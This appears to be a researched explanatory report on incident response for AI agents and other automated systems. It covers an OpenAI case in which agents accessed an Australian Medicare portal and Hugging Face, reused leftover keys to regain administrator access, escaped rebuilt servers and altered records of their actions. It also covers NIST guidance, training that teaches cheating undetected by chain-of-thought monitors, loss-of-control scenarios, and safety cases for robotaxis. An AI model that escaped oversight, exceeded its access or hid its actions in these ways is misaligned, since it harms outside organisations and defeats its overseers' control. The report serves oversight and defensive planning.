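In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. In October the company admitted that its response had been inadequate.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* puts the interval between the breach and the report to the government at 84 days, so the breach happened on about 18 June. OpenAI found out in August, so it took 44 to 74 days to notice the breach and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. American nuclear plants have half an hour for both steps. The first delay was a failure of monitoring, but the second is harder to excuse because by then the company knew whom to call.

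OpenAI contacted Hugging Face much faster, on the day it found the connection. But Hugging Face had already detected the intruder and replaced two of the stolen credentials. Delays in reporting do the most harm to organisations that haven't noticed an intrusion, because they depend entirely on the developer to tell them.

Other AI developers were slow too:

| Developer | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
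| OpenAI | Access to the Medicare portal | 84 days until it told the government |
| Anthropic | A model sends a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia | 72 days until anyone detected it |
| Google | A breach by its Gemini model in May | About four months until it confirmed the breach |

Writing in TechRadar, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action that four developers disclosed between July and October, and thinks the true number is above 80. By his count, about half of the disclosed cases reached an outside party. He has a commercial interest in the subject. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them publicly.

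Victims can also lose evidence if they are warned late. An organisation that keeps its access logs for 90 days has six days left to save the oldest relevant ones if it is warned after 84 days. If the warning comes after four months, those logs have already been deleted. The TechRadar article therefore advises possible victims to keep logs longer and store them where no agent can reach them.

### The October 2026 practices

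On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Its title follows an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov. The ten practices are voluntary and apply mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

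A *control incident*, as The National Law Review summarises the definition, is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on their task or means of overseeing them. A *near-miss* creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Unlike an ordinary cyberattack, in which somebody targets a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system itself, and it may also take the form of an unauthorised payment or movement of machinery.

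An event can count as a control incident even if no outsider is harmed. If one agent's forbidden use of the internet was significant enough, OpenAI already had a control incident in late May. If not, it had at least a near-miss.

The word "uninstructed" excludes cases where an attacker caused the behaviour, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads. The TechRadar article objects that this leaves a gap for organisations whose agents may be attacked this way. The exclusion is reasonable for a record of what agents do on their own initiative, but it would be a bad condition for triggering a shutdown, because on the first day nobody may know whether an attacker was involved. The practices seem to avoid this problem. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity,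 failed controls, and monitors that stop working or are tampered with. Staff can recognise all of these without knowing the cause.

The practices follow an incident through five stages:

| Stage | What the agencies recommend | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need; build ways to stop them quickly; start only when senior leaders accept the risk | Tools for stopping a whole type of test were still in development in August |
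| Detect | Monitor the model, the software around it, the computer and the network; keep agents away from monitors and logs | Chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the tests |
| Respond | Stop the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and preserve evidence | Staff began stopping tests after 5 hours 34 minutes and found the last model version after ten days |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified versions and test the controls before restarting | Tests resumed after the July rebuild, and agents soon got out again |
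| Report | Tell affected parties, meet legal duties and share lessons | OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the link, but took 84 days to tell Australia |

**Shutdown.** Besides stopping the agents, staff should cancel every credential they have used, rebuild compromised systems, and remove hidden communication channels and any code that would let an agent back in. Otherwise, other agents could use the access left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a key that earlier agents had left on a server and used it to regain administrator access.

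The agencies also want operators to keep the model, its logs and the actions it tried but failed to carry out. Keeping all this can conflict with a quick clean-up. OpenAI took its main model out of use but kept it in restricted storage. People should verify the key facts of an investigation, and operators should cross-check them with models from a different family, since a related model might share the suspect model's faults.

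**Restart.** Before agents resume work, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms function, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. Operators can replay what the agents did, but this only tests whether the old routes are closed. A replay would probably have revealed little on 6 July, because the repair seemed to work. The agents' first three attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed, but they found another route less than two days later. To find new routes, somebody has to attack the controls as a capable agent would. The agencies also recommend this, using both people and AI systems, but say operators should use AI systems only where a stray attack cannot harm critical systems.

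If an incident happens during training, recovery is harder because the model learns from whatever the operator does next. For example, if an operator lowers the score of every run in which a monitor catches an agent cheating, the agent may learn to stop cheating or to cheat without mentioning it in its chain of thought, since either raises its score. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither rewards the behaviour that led to the incident nor makes it harder to detect next time. OpenAI had found that one of its training runs reinforced attempts to probe the limits of the test environment.

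Operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. They should report cyber incidents to CISA where the law requires it, and voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with units at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want these voluntary reports to explain why the agent acted as it did, not only which system it entered. They also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. Because this standard is vaguer than a deadline in hours, a company that has waited 84 days can still argue that it could not feasibly have told the public earlier.

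### Doubts about voluntary practices

The practices leave the decision to restart with an organisation's senior leaders, who must be satisfied with the remaining risk but also have a release date to meet. If the two OpenAI employees described their exchange accurately, the company's executives were satisfied with the risk before the break-in. The agencies recommend independent auditors as a check, but a company that is behind schedule can decide not to hire any or limit what they examine, as OpenAI did when it limited METR and Redwood to one week.

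A binding rule would not have been enough either. Knight Capital was subject to one and believed it complied. The National Law Review expects even voluntary practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and to affect contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That would put pressure on developers, though mostly after somebody has suffered a loss.

The agencies present the practices as one step in a longer programme. Raunak and Cihon (2026), presenting *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop on 14 May, said that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for AI to be added to existing federal guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST now plans to update its main guide to computer security incidents, possibly with a separate part on harm from misuse and malfunctions.

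### When nobody can switch it off

OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on computers it controlled. *Loss of control* is a worse case. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, defines it as human oversight failing to adequately constrain a general-purpose autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The report argues that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the risk. This threshold is much higher than that for a control incident. The lower threshold is more useful for starting a response, because a company that waits for signs of catastrophe may have no time left. Extreme measures, such as cutting off a service that many people use, make more sense at the higher one.

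Such a response needs the same four decisions as the one at OpenAI, but each is harder.

The first is how to detect the problem. An agent that can read a monitoring tool's credentials may be able to disable the tool, so responders have to treat a monitor that stops reporting as an alarm. The agencies also recommend placing *canaries*, decoys that no agent should touch, where an escaped agent is likely to find them.

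Somebody then has to pass the alarm on. Participants at the NIST workshop warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. A protocol that goes through several layers of management would be too slow, like the phone calls at the hypothetical chemical plant.

The third question is who may order a shutdown. Inside a company, the engineer on duty can do so if managers have agreed to it beforehand. Between organisations it is less clear, because the October practices give no agency the power to stop a company's model. San Francisco's mayor had the same problem with Waymo during the blackout.

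The last is what a shutdown can reach. Workshop participants pointed out that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that has access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The difficulty grows with the number of copies. Suppose that an operator has a 99 percent chance of finding and stopping each copy, independently of the others:

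chance of stopping all of them = 0.99 ^ (number of copies)

That is 90 percent for ten copies, 37 percent for 100 and about 0.004 percent for 1,000. The version OpenAI overlooked until 29 July shows that a company can miss a copy even on its own computers. The agencies therefore tell operators to watch most closely for agents that copy a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, or run a model where nobody is monitoring it.

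Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model whatever the developer decides. OpenAI expects open models to soon have capabilities comparable to those of its agents. No shutdown order would work on these open models, because nobody controls all the copies.

A widely used model can also be dangerous to switch off. If hospitals or power companies depend on it, a shutdown becomes a common-cause failure, disrupting them all at once. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations may suspend far more than necessary if they cannot tell how far an incident has spread. Its framework for responding to AI incidents therefore emphasises the ability to see what a system is doing and contain part of it.

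An older model could serve as the fallback, but only if it doesn't have the same fault. At Knight, reverting to the previous version increased the losses. Two OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a third regained administrator access on 19 July. Replacing a misbehaving model with a closely related one may produce the same behaviour, so a safer fallback would be a model from another developer or a manual procedure. Keeping either ready costs money, and staff have to practise using it, which is one purpose of the exercises in the next section.

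If nobody can stop an agent, its targets can still cut off its access. An agent on an unknown computer needs passwords, keys and network connections to do harm elsewhere, and the organisations that issued them can cancel them. Hugging Face did this without knowing whose agent it was facing or needing OpenAI's permission. It also used open AI models to reconstruct the incident. Because these models are freely available, they cannot be recalled, but for the same reason no other company could cut off Hugging Face's use of them.

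## How an emergency response is checked before it is needed

Most of the responses that failed in the earlier cases had passed some check. Boeing had watched pilots stop a moving stabiliser in a simulator, and Knight's compliance staff had confirmed that the firm's trading controls worked as intended. Both checks covered less than the emergency that followed. Engineers can check a response more widely by analysing hazards, counting past successes, causing faults on purpose, holding exercises, writing safety cases and bringing in auditors.

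### Looking for unsafe instructions

*Hazard analysis* is a search for ways a system could cause harm, done before any harm occurs. In traditional techniques, analysts go through the parts and work out how each could break. These techniques would have missed much of what went wrong with Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout, because hardly anything in the cars broke.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this kind of problem. Accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between parts, none of which may have failed, as Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*. STPA therefore looks at the instructions that people and machines give one another and the information they get back. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four steps:

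1. List the losses to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what instructs whom, and what information returns.
3. Ask how each instruction could be unsafe.
4. Work out why somebody might give an unsafe instruction, or why a good one might have no effect.

A missing instruction can be unsafe, and so can one that does harm when given, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long, or ends too soon.

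Consider a robotaxi company. The loss to avoid is an ambulance or fire engine arriving late, and the dangerous state is a robotaxi standing in its way. The diagram has four parties:

| Who instructs | Whom | Instruction | Information that should return |
|---|---|---|---|
| City dispatcher | Operations manager | Clear this area | Whether the cars have left |
| Operations manager | Remote assistants | Answer these cars first | How many cars are waiting, and the longest wait |
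| Operations manager | Vehicles | Return to the depot | Where each car is and whether it is moving |
| Remote assistant | Vehicle | You may cross | Live video, and whether the car moved |

The third step gives results like these for two of the instructions:

| Problem | Assistant approves a crossing | Manager recalls the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car waits in the junction | More cars arrive and get stuck |
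| Harmful | The car crosses in front of a fire engine outside the camera's view | Hundreds of cars set off through dark junctions and ask for help |
| Badly timed | The gap in traffic has closed | The assistants are already overloaded |
| Wrong length | The car acts on an approval that is minutes old | Service resumes before the traffic lights do |

The fourth step looks for causes. A manager may recall the fleet too late because each assistant sees one request at a time and nobody reports the total, or because he is unsure whether he can suspend the service without asking an executive. He may also give the order in time, but the cars stay where they are because each one is waiting for an assistant's approval to cross. In that case everyone has done their job and no part has failed, but the rule that cars must wait for approval has blocked the recall.

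Waymo (2025) describes its cars as being in control at all times and not relying solely on what an assistant tells them. A car can therefore reject a harmful approval, but a good approval is also more likely to have no effect. STPA helps to expose such trade-offs because analysts using it consider both errors.

Each cause leads to a requirement. Approvals should expire within seconds, the manager's screen should show the longest wait, and the manager should be able to suspend the service without anyone else's approval. The dispatcher also needs to be told whether the street is clear, because sending an order within California's two-minute limit does not show that it is.

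This example benefits from hindsight about the blackout, and the method has limits even when applied carefully. It can show that an approval might come too late, but not how often or by how much. The queue calculation in the Waymo section provided that information. The result also depends on what the analysts include. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of a driverless car, identified remote operation as an important source of unsafe instructions. But its detailed example left out human errors in remote operation and concentrated on the vehicle's surroundings. An analysis with those boundaries could not have found an overloaded team of assistants.

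The analysis need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Google later estimated that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### What these methods found at AI developers

Mylius applied STPA to an AI company that uses its own models for research. One cause he identified for a late shutdown was that security staff notice the problem but lack the authority to overrule research leaders who want to finish urgent work. He published this in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The two OpenAI employees who said that executives had put release dates ahead of their warnings described a similar conflict.

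Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, combined STPA with two related methods to study a generic developer, which they reconstructed from companies' published safety documents and other public sources. They used one method to check whether a plan names somebody for every action it mentions, and found four actions with nobody named, including reporting incidents and deciding to pause or restrict a system. With the same method, they found that somebody had the authority to expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody had the matching authority to reduce it.

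Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly, but a regulator or customer cannot check an undisclosed assignment. In an emergency, a lack of authority to reduce use matters more than a lack of authority to expand it.

The STPA part of the study examined a case in which the command to stop an agent comes after the agent has done harm. The stop mechanism works, but the command is late because the warning waits in a queue or the company's decision procedure takes too long. OpenAI's shutdown on 19 July 2026 was late in this way because staff first had to work out what the alert meant.

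The findings describe possible hazards and do not measure any company. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank the hazards, because they had no data on how often each might occur. They reviewed possible causes suggested by a language model, and they note that other analysts would probably draw a different diagram. One of their methods also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards. That assumption does not hold for agents like those at OpenAI, some of which altered records of what they had done.

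### How many successes are enough?

Hazard analysis identifies what an emergency response has to do. Tests can then show how reliably the response does it, but emergency functions have to be so reliable that it is hard to run enough tests to demonstrate this.

Suppose that a backup fails with probability *p* each time it has to work. The chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A cautious engineer who has seen *n* successes and no failures asks how large *p* could be before such a record became implausible. The usual choice is the value of *p* that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

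(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

This value is the *95 percent upper bound* on the failure rate.

| Successes with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Autoland's only emergency landing |
| 50 | 5.8% | The valve at the hypothetical chemical plant |
| 300 | 1% | A claim of 99 percent reliability |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | A claim of 99.9 percent reliability |

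A plant that tests its generator once a month would need 250 years to complete 3,000 successful tests. A company with 100 identical generators would need two and a half years, provided they are all in similar condition. A single failure raises the number of tests required from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

The valve's true failure rate may be far below the 5.8 percent bound. An engineer who knows the valve's design and its record at other plants can reasonably believe that the rate is lower. But that belief rests on this other evidence, and somebody has to check whether the evidence applies to this valve.

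The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the emergency. Running a generator for ten minutes on a dry morning is little evidence that it will run for a day in a flooded building. The tests must be separate demands too. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions during the blackout, which placed thousands of demands on the software that recognises a dark signal. But the evening was closer to a single demand on the team of remote assistants, who could not meet it.

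### When two backups share a weakness

A designer who cannot prove that one backup is reliable enough may add another. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Suppose instead that a tenth of each backup's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or a software error:

chance that both fail = 0.1 × 1/1,000 + (0.9 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1/10,000

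The pair is about 100 times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests.

| Backups, each failing once in 1,000 demands | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two | 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 1% | About 1 in 90,000 |

A third backup barely helps if one flood can disable all three, and making the backups less alike helps much more. After the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators still supplied power. It stood on higher ground and was cooled by air, while most of the others depended on seawater pumps.

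It is hard to know what fraction of the backups' failures have a shared cause. Testing each backup separately will not reveal it, even if every test succeeds. Testing the pair together would take about 30,000 demands without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000. In practice, engineers look for shared causes by inspection, checking whether the backups share a room, power supply, maintenance crew, fuel delivery or software version.

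At an AI developer, the shared cause may be a group of managers. Carlucci and colleagues describe how the same policies set agents' permissions, alarm thresholds and code review rules. If staff are busy and tired of false alarms, each of these may loosen a little for reasons that seem sensible at the time, so that safeguards that look independent weaken together.

A human reviewer may also be less independent than they appear, because a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation of its code before the code itself tends to confirm the explanation. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. They derived both problems from public descriptions and did not observe them inside a company.

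### Causing the fault on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately creating a fault and watching how the system responds. Engineers decide beforehand what normal operation looks like, disturb a small part of the system, compare it with an undisturbed part, and stop if the effects spread.

The video company Netflix has long run software that switches off its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. It also rehearsed losing an entire region of the Amazon data centres it rents. On 20 September 2015, a fault in Amazon's database service caused hours of trouble in one region, and Netflix used the fallback it had practised. By its own account, its service dipped only briefly, which it credited to the rehearsals.

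Testing with random faults can make unsafe driving software look safe. In 2019 Saurabh Jha and colleagues tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulation. Several weeks of random faults produced no dangerous situation. They then built a statistical model to pick faults that would occur when the car had little safety margin, and found 561 dangerous ones in under four hours. A wrong speed reading on an empty road may disappear before it matters, but the same reading can cause a crash when the car ahead is braking.

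Engineers also inject only the faults they can imagine, and Cruise's employees had thought the sequence of events that led to the 2023 crash was too far-fetched to predict.

Testing an emergency response can itself cause an accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of an emergency function. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators needed about a minute to reach full output, and engineers wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until then. Operators ran the reactor at 200 megawatts of heat, a level at which it was unstable, although the plan called for at least 700. They also blocked an automatic shutdown signal so that they could repeat the test if it failed.

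A disaster recovery test that cost Knight money in 2011 followed the same pattern, with less drastic results. Anyone who tests a fallback therefore needs to be able to stop the test without relying on the equipment being tested, and has to leave the other safety systems on.

### Drills and tabletop exercises

Fault injection tests machines well, but the human response depends on who is on duty and what they expect. In a *drill*, staff carry out the response. In a *tabletop exercise*, they talk through a scenario, which costs less and is good for finding out who believes they have authority over what. Neither is strong evidence if the organisers arrange for it to succeed.

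| | Scripted exercise | Graded exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Staff know it in advance | Only the controllers know it |
| Participants | Selected and waiting | Whoever is on duty |
| Clock | Skips the slow parts | Runs in real time |
| Assessor | The organiser | Someone outside the team |
| Result | A list of lessons | Pass or fail, against limits set beforehand |

American nuclear exercises have several of these features. A robotaxi company could run a similar exercise in which controllers, without warning, send the assistants on duty 140 simulated requests a minute, as in the hypothetical blackout described earlier, while a city dispatcher calls the hotline and orders cars out of an area. The company would pass if somebody answered the dispatcher within 30 seconds and the last car left within a set time. In a tabletop discussion of the same event, somebody would probably say that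 more assistants would log on, but the company wouldn't learn how long that takes.

The evidence that drills improve performance is mixed. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where emergencies are frequent enough to count. Southmead Hospital in Bristol began regular emergency training for all its maternity staff around 2000. Tim Draycott and colleagues reported in 2008 that, among babies whose shoulders had become stuck during birth, the share who were injured had fallen from 9.3 to 2.3 percent. The study compared one hospital before and after the training, so other changes may have contributed. A later randomised trial of similar training in 12 Scottish maternity units found no clear improvement in the condition of newborns. The effect may depend on how thoroughly a hospital adopts the training, or the Bristol result may have overstated the benefit.

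The problems an exercise reveals also have to be fixed. In July 2004, American officials spent several days rehearsing their response to an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans, then postponed follow-up work for lack of money. When Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, they had not finished planning how to evacuate people without cars.

Exercises for AI incidents are recent. CISA held its first in June 2024, a four-hour tabletop at a Microsoft site in Virginia with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. A second followed in San Francisco that September, and in January 2025 CISA published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. These exercises let organisations practise working together, as OpenAI and Hugging Face had to do in July 2026. But CISA published no response times or scores, and the scenarios dealt with cybersecurity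 incidents affecting AI systems, not with a developer losing track of its own agents.

Mylius suggests that developers share the causes they identify through STPA with governments, which could build exercises from them. This would make the exercises more realistic, since the developer knows its own weak points best. It would also require companies to give governments a list of ways they might fail.

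### Arguing that a fallback is safe

A safety case brings this evidence together in one argument. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a company to state its safety claims, the reasoning behind them and the evidence for each. It lists many hazards and mistakes that the argument should address, but does not prescribe particular tests or designs. The company must also monitor whether its claims remain true once the product is in use.

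For a robotaxi, the main claim might be that a car that cannot continue does not keep blocking emergency vehicles. The argument could divide this into four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises that it is stuck | Simulation and fault injection | Cars that stand still without asking for help |
| An assistant answers within 30 seconds | Response times | Longer waits in a surge |
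| The assistant can get the car moving | Records of past requests | Cars that reject every proposal |
| Otherwise somebody moves it within ten minutes | Retrieval times and drills with emergency crews | An override that fails without a phone signal |

A claim that requests for help are answered quickly would look well supported on almost any day, so a reviewer has to ask whether it covers a blackout and how many cars could need help at once. Monitoring can expose a false claim, but only after something has gone wrong. The trouble with Waymo's hotline in June 2025 was a reason to reconsider any such claim.

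A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, but left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A reviewer therefore needs enough time, knowledge and independence to look for what the safety case leaves out.

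California made safety cases compulsory for driverless cars in April 2026. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, an applicant has to submit a "comprehensive description" of its safety case with 14 elements. Several concern emergencies:

- when a car asks for remote assistance, and how quickly it gets a response
- the average and maximum delay between car and assistant, and how the company tested that its operations can cope with it
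- how the company tests its incident response plans, for example through simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises
- how the car and the company respond after a crash.

The list does not include the number of assistants on duty or the largest surge they could handle. An applicant may state its expected fleet size, but the DMV would also need the staff figure to work out the number of cars per assistant. The required delay figures may not help either, because if they cover only the data link, a company could report a fraction of a second while its cars wait half an hour for a person.

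An applicant for a deployment permit must also report each *vehicle immobilisation* from the previous 12 months. The rule defines this as a stop in a traffic lane that ends with someone retrieving or driving the car. By that definition, only about 64 of the 1,593 stoppages that Waymo reported for the blackout would count, however long the others blocked the road.

The requirement is still a large step, because test mileage is weak evidence about rare failures. The law firm Covington notes that an ordinary driverless car needs at least 100,000 test miles before commercial use. By the 3/*n* rule, if those miles passed without a serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 33,000 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every 500,000 miles. The argument in the safety case has to cover the difference between that bound and the human crash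 rate.

Companies objected that the requirement went further than UL 4600, but the DMV rejected the objection, according to Covington. The DMV will judge the content of each safety case and may consult outside experts. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to submit an updated safety case if it wants to change certain conditions of its permit. The rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" that a permit holder must avoid, so a lot depends on how the DMV uses its discretion.

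### What the auditors examined at Waymo

In November 2025, a month before the blackout, Waymo announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and its safety case programme. Waymo said it was the first driverless car company to complete independent audits of both.

The auditors reviewed how Waymo trains its remote assistance staff and puts their procedures into practice, and spent several days watching operations at a site. They confirmed that the programme followed an industry best practice on remote assistance from a consortium called AVSC. Waymo did not mention how many requests the team could handle at once, how long requests would wait in a surge, or whether it had tested the team with a simulated surge.

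The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff to check how Waymo's safety case programme writes claims, gathers evidence and manages the process. They found that the programme met AVSC's guidance and an international standard for safety cases. This supports the view that Waymo builds its safety cases in an orderly way, but it does not establish that any particular claim is true, such as a claim that a stuck car will get help quickly.

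The audit may well have been accurate, since an assistant can be well trained and follow every procedure while 500 cars wait in the queue. The auditors compared Waymo's practices with a standard, so they could easily have missed problems that the standard did not cover. Waymo had also helped to shape such standards. In announcing an earlier TÜV SÜD review of its programme for working with emergency crews, Waymo (2024) quoted its head of safety best practices as saying that the company had spent years "informing industry best practices". Companies with practical experience have a lot to contribute to a standard, but their involvement makes an audit against it less independent, even if the auditor is independent.

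Waymo announced the earlier review a year before the blackout, which left San Francisco's dispatchers on hold on the company's emergency hotline. An auditor could have tested the hotline by having several dispatchers call at once on an evening when the assistants were already busy.
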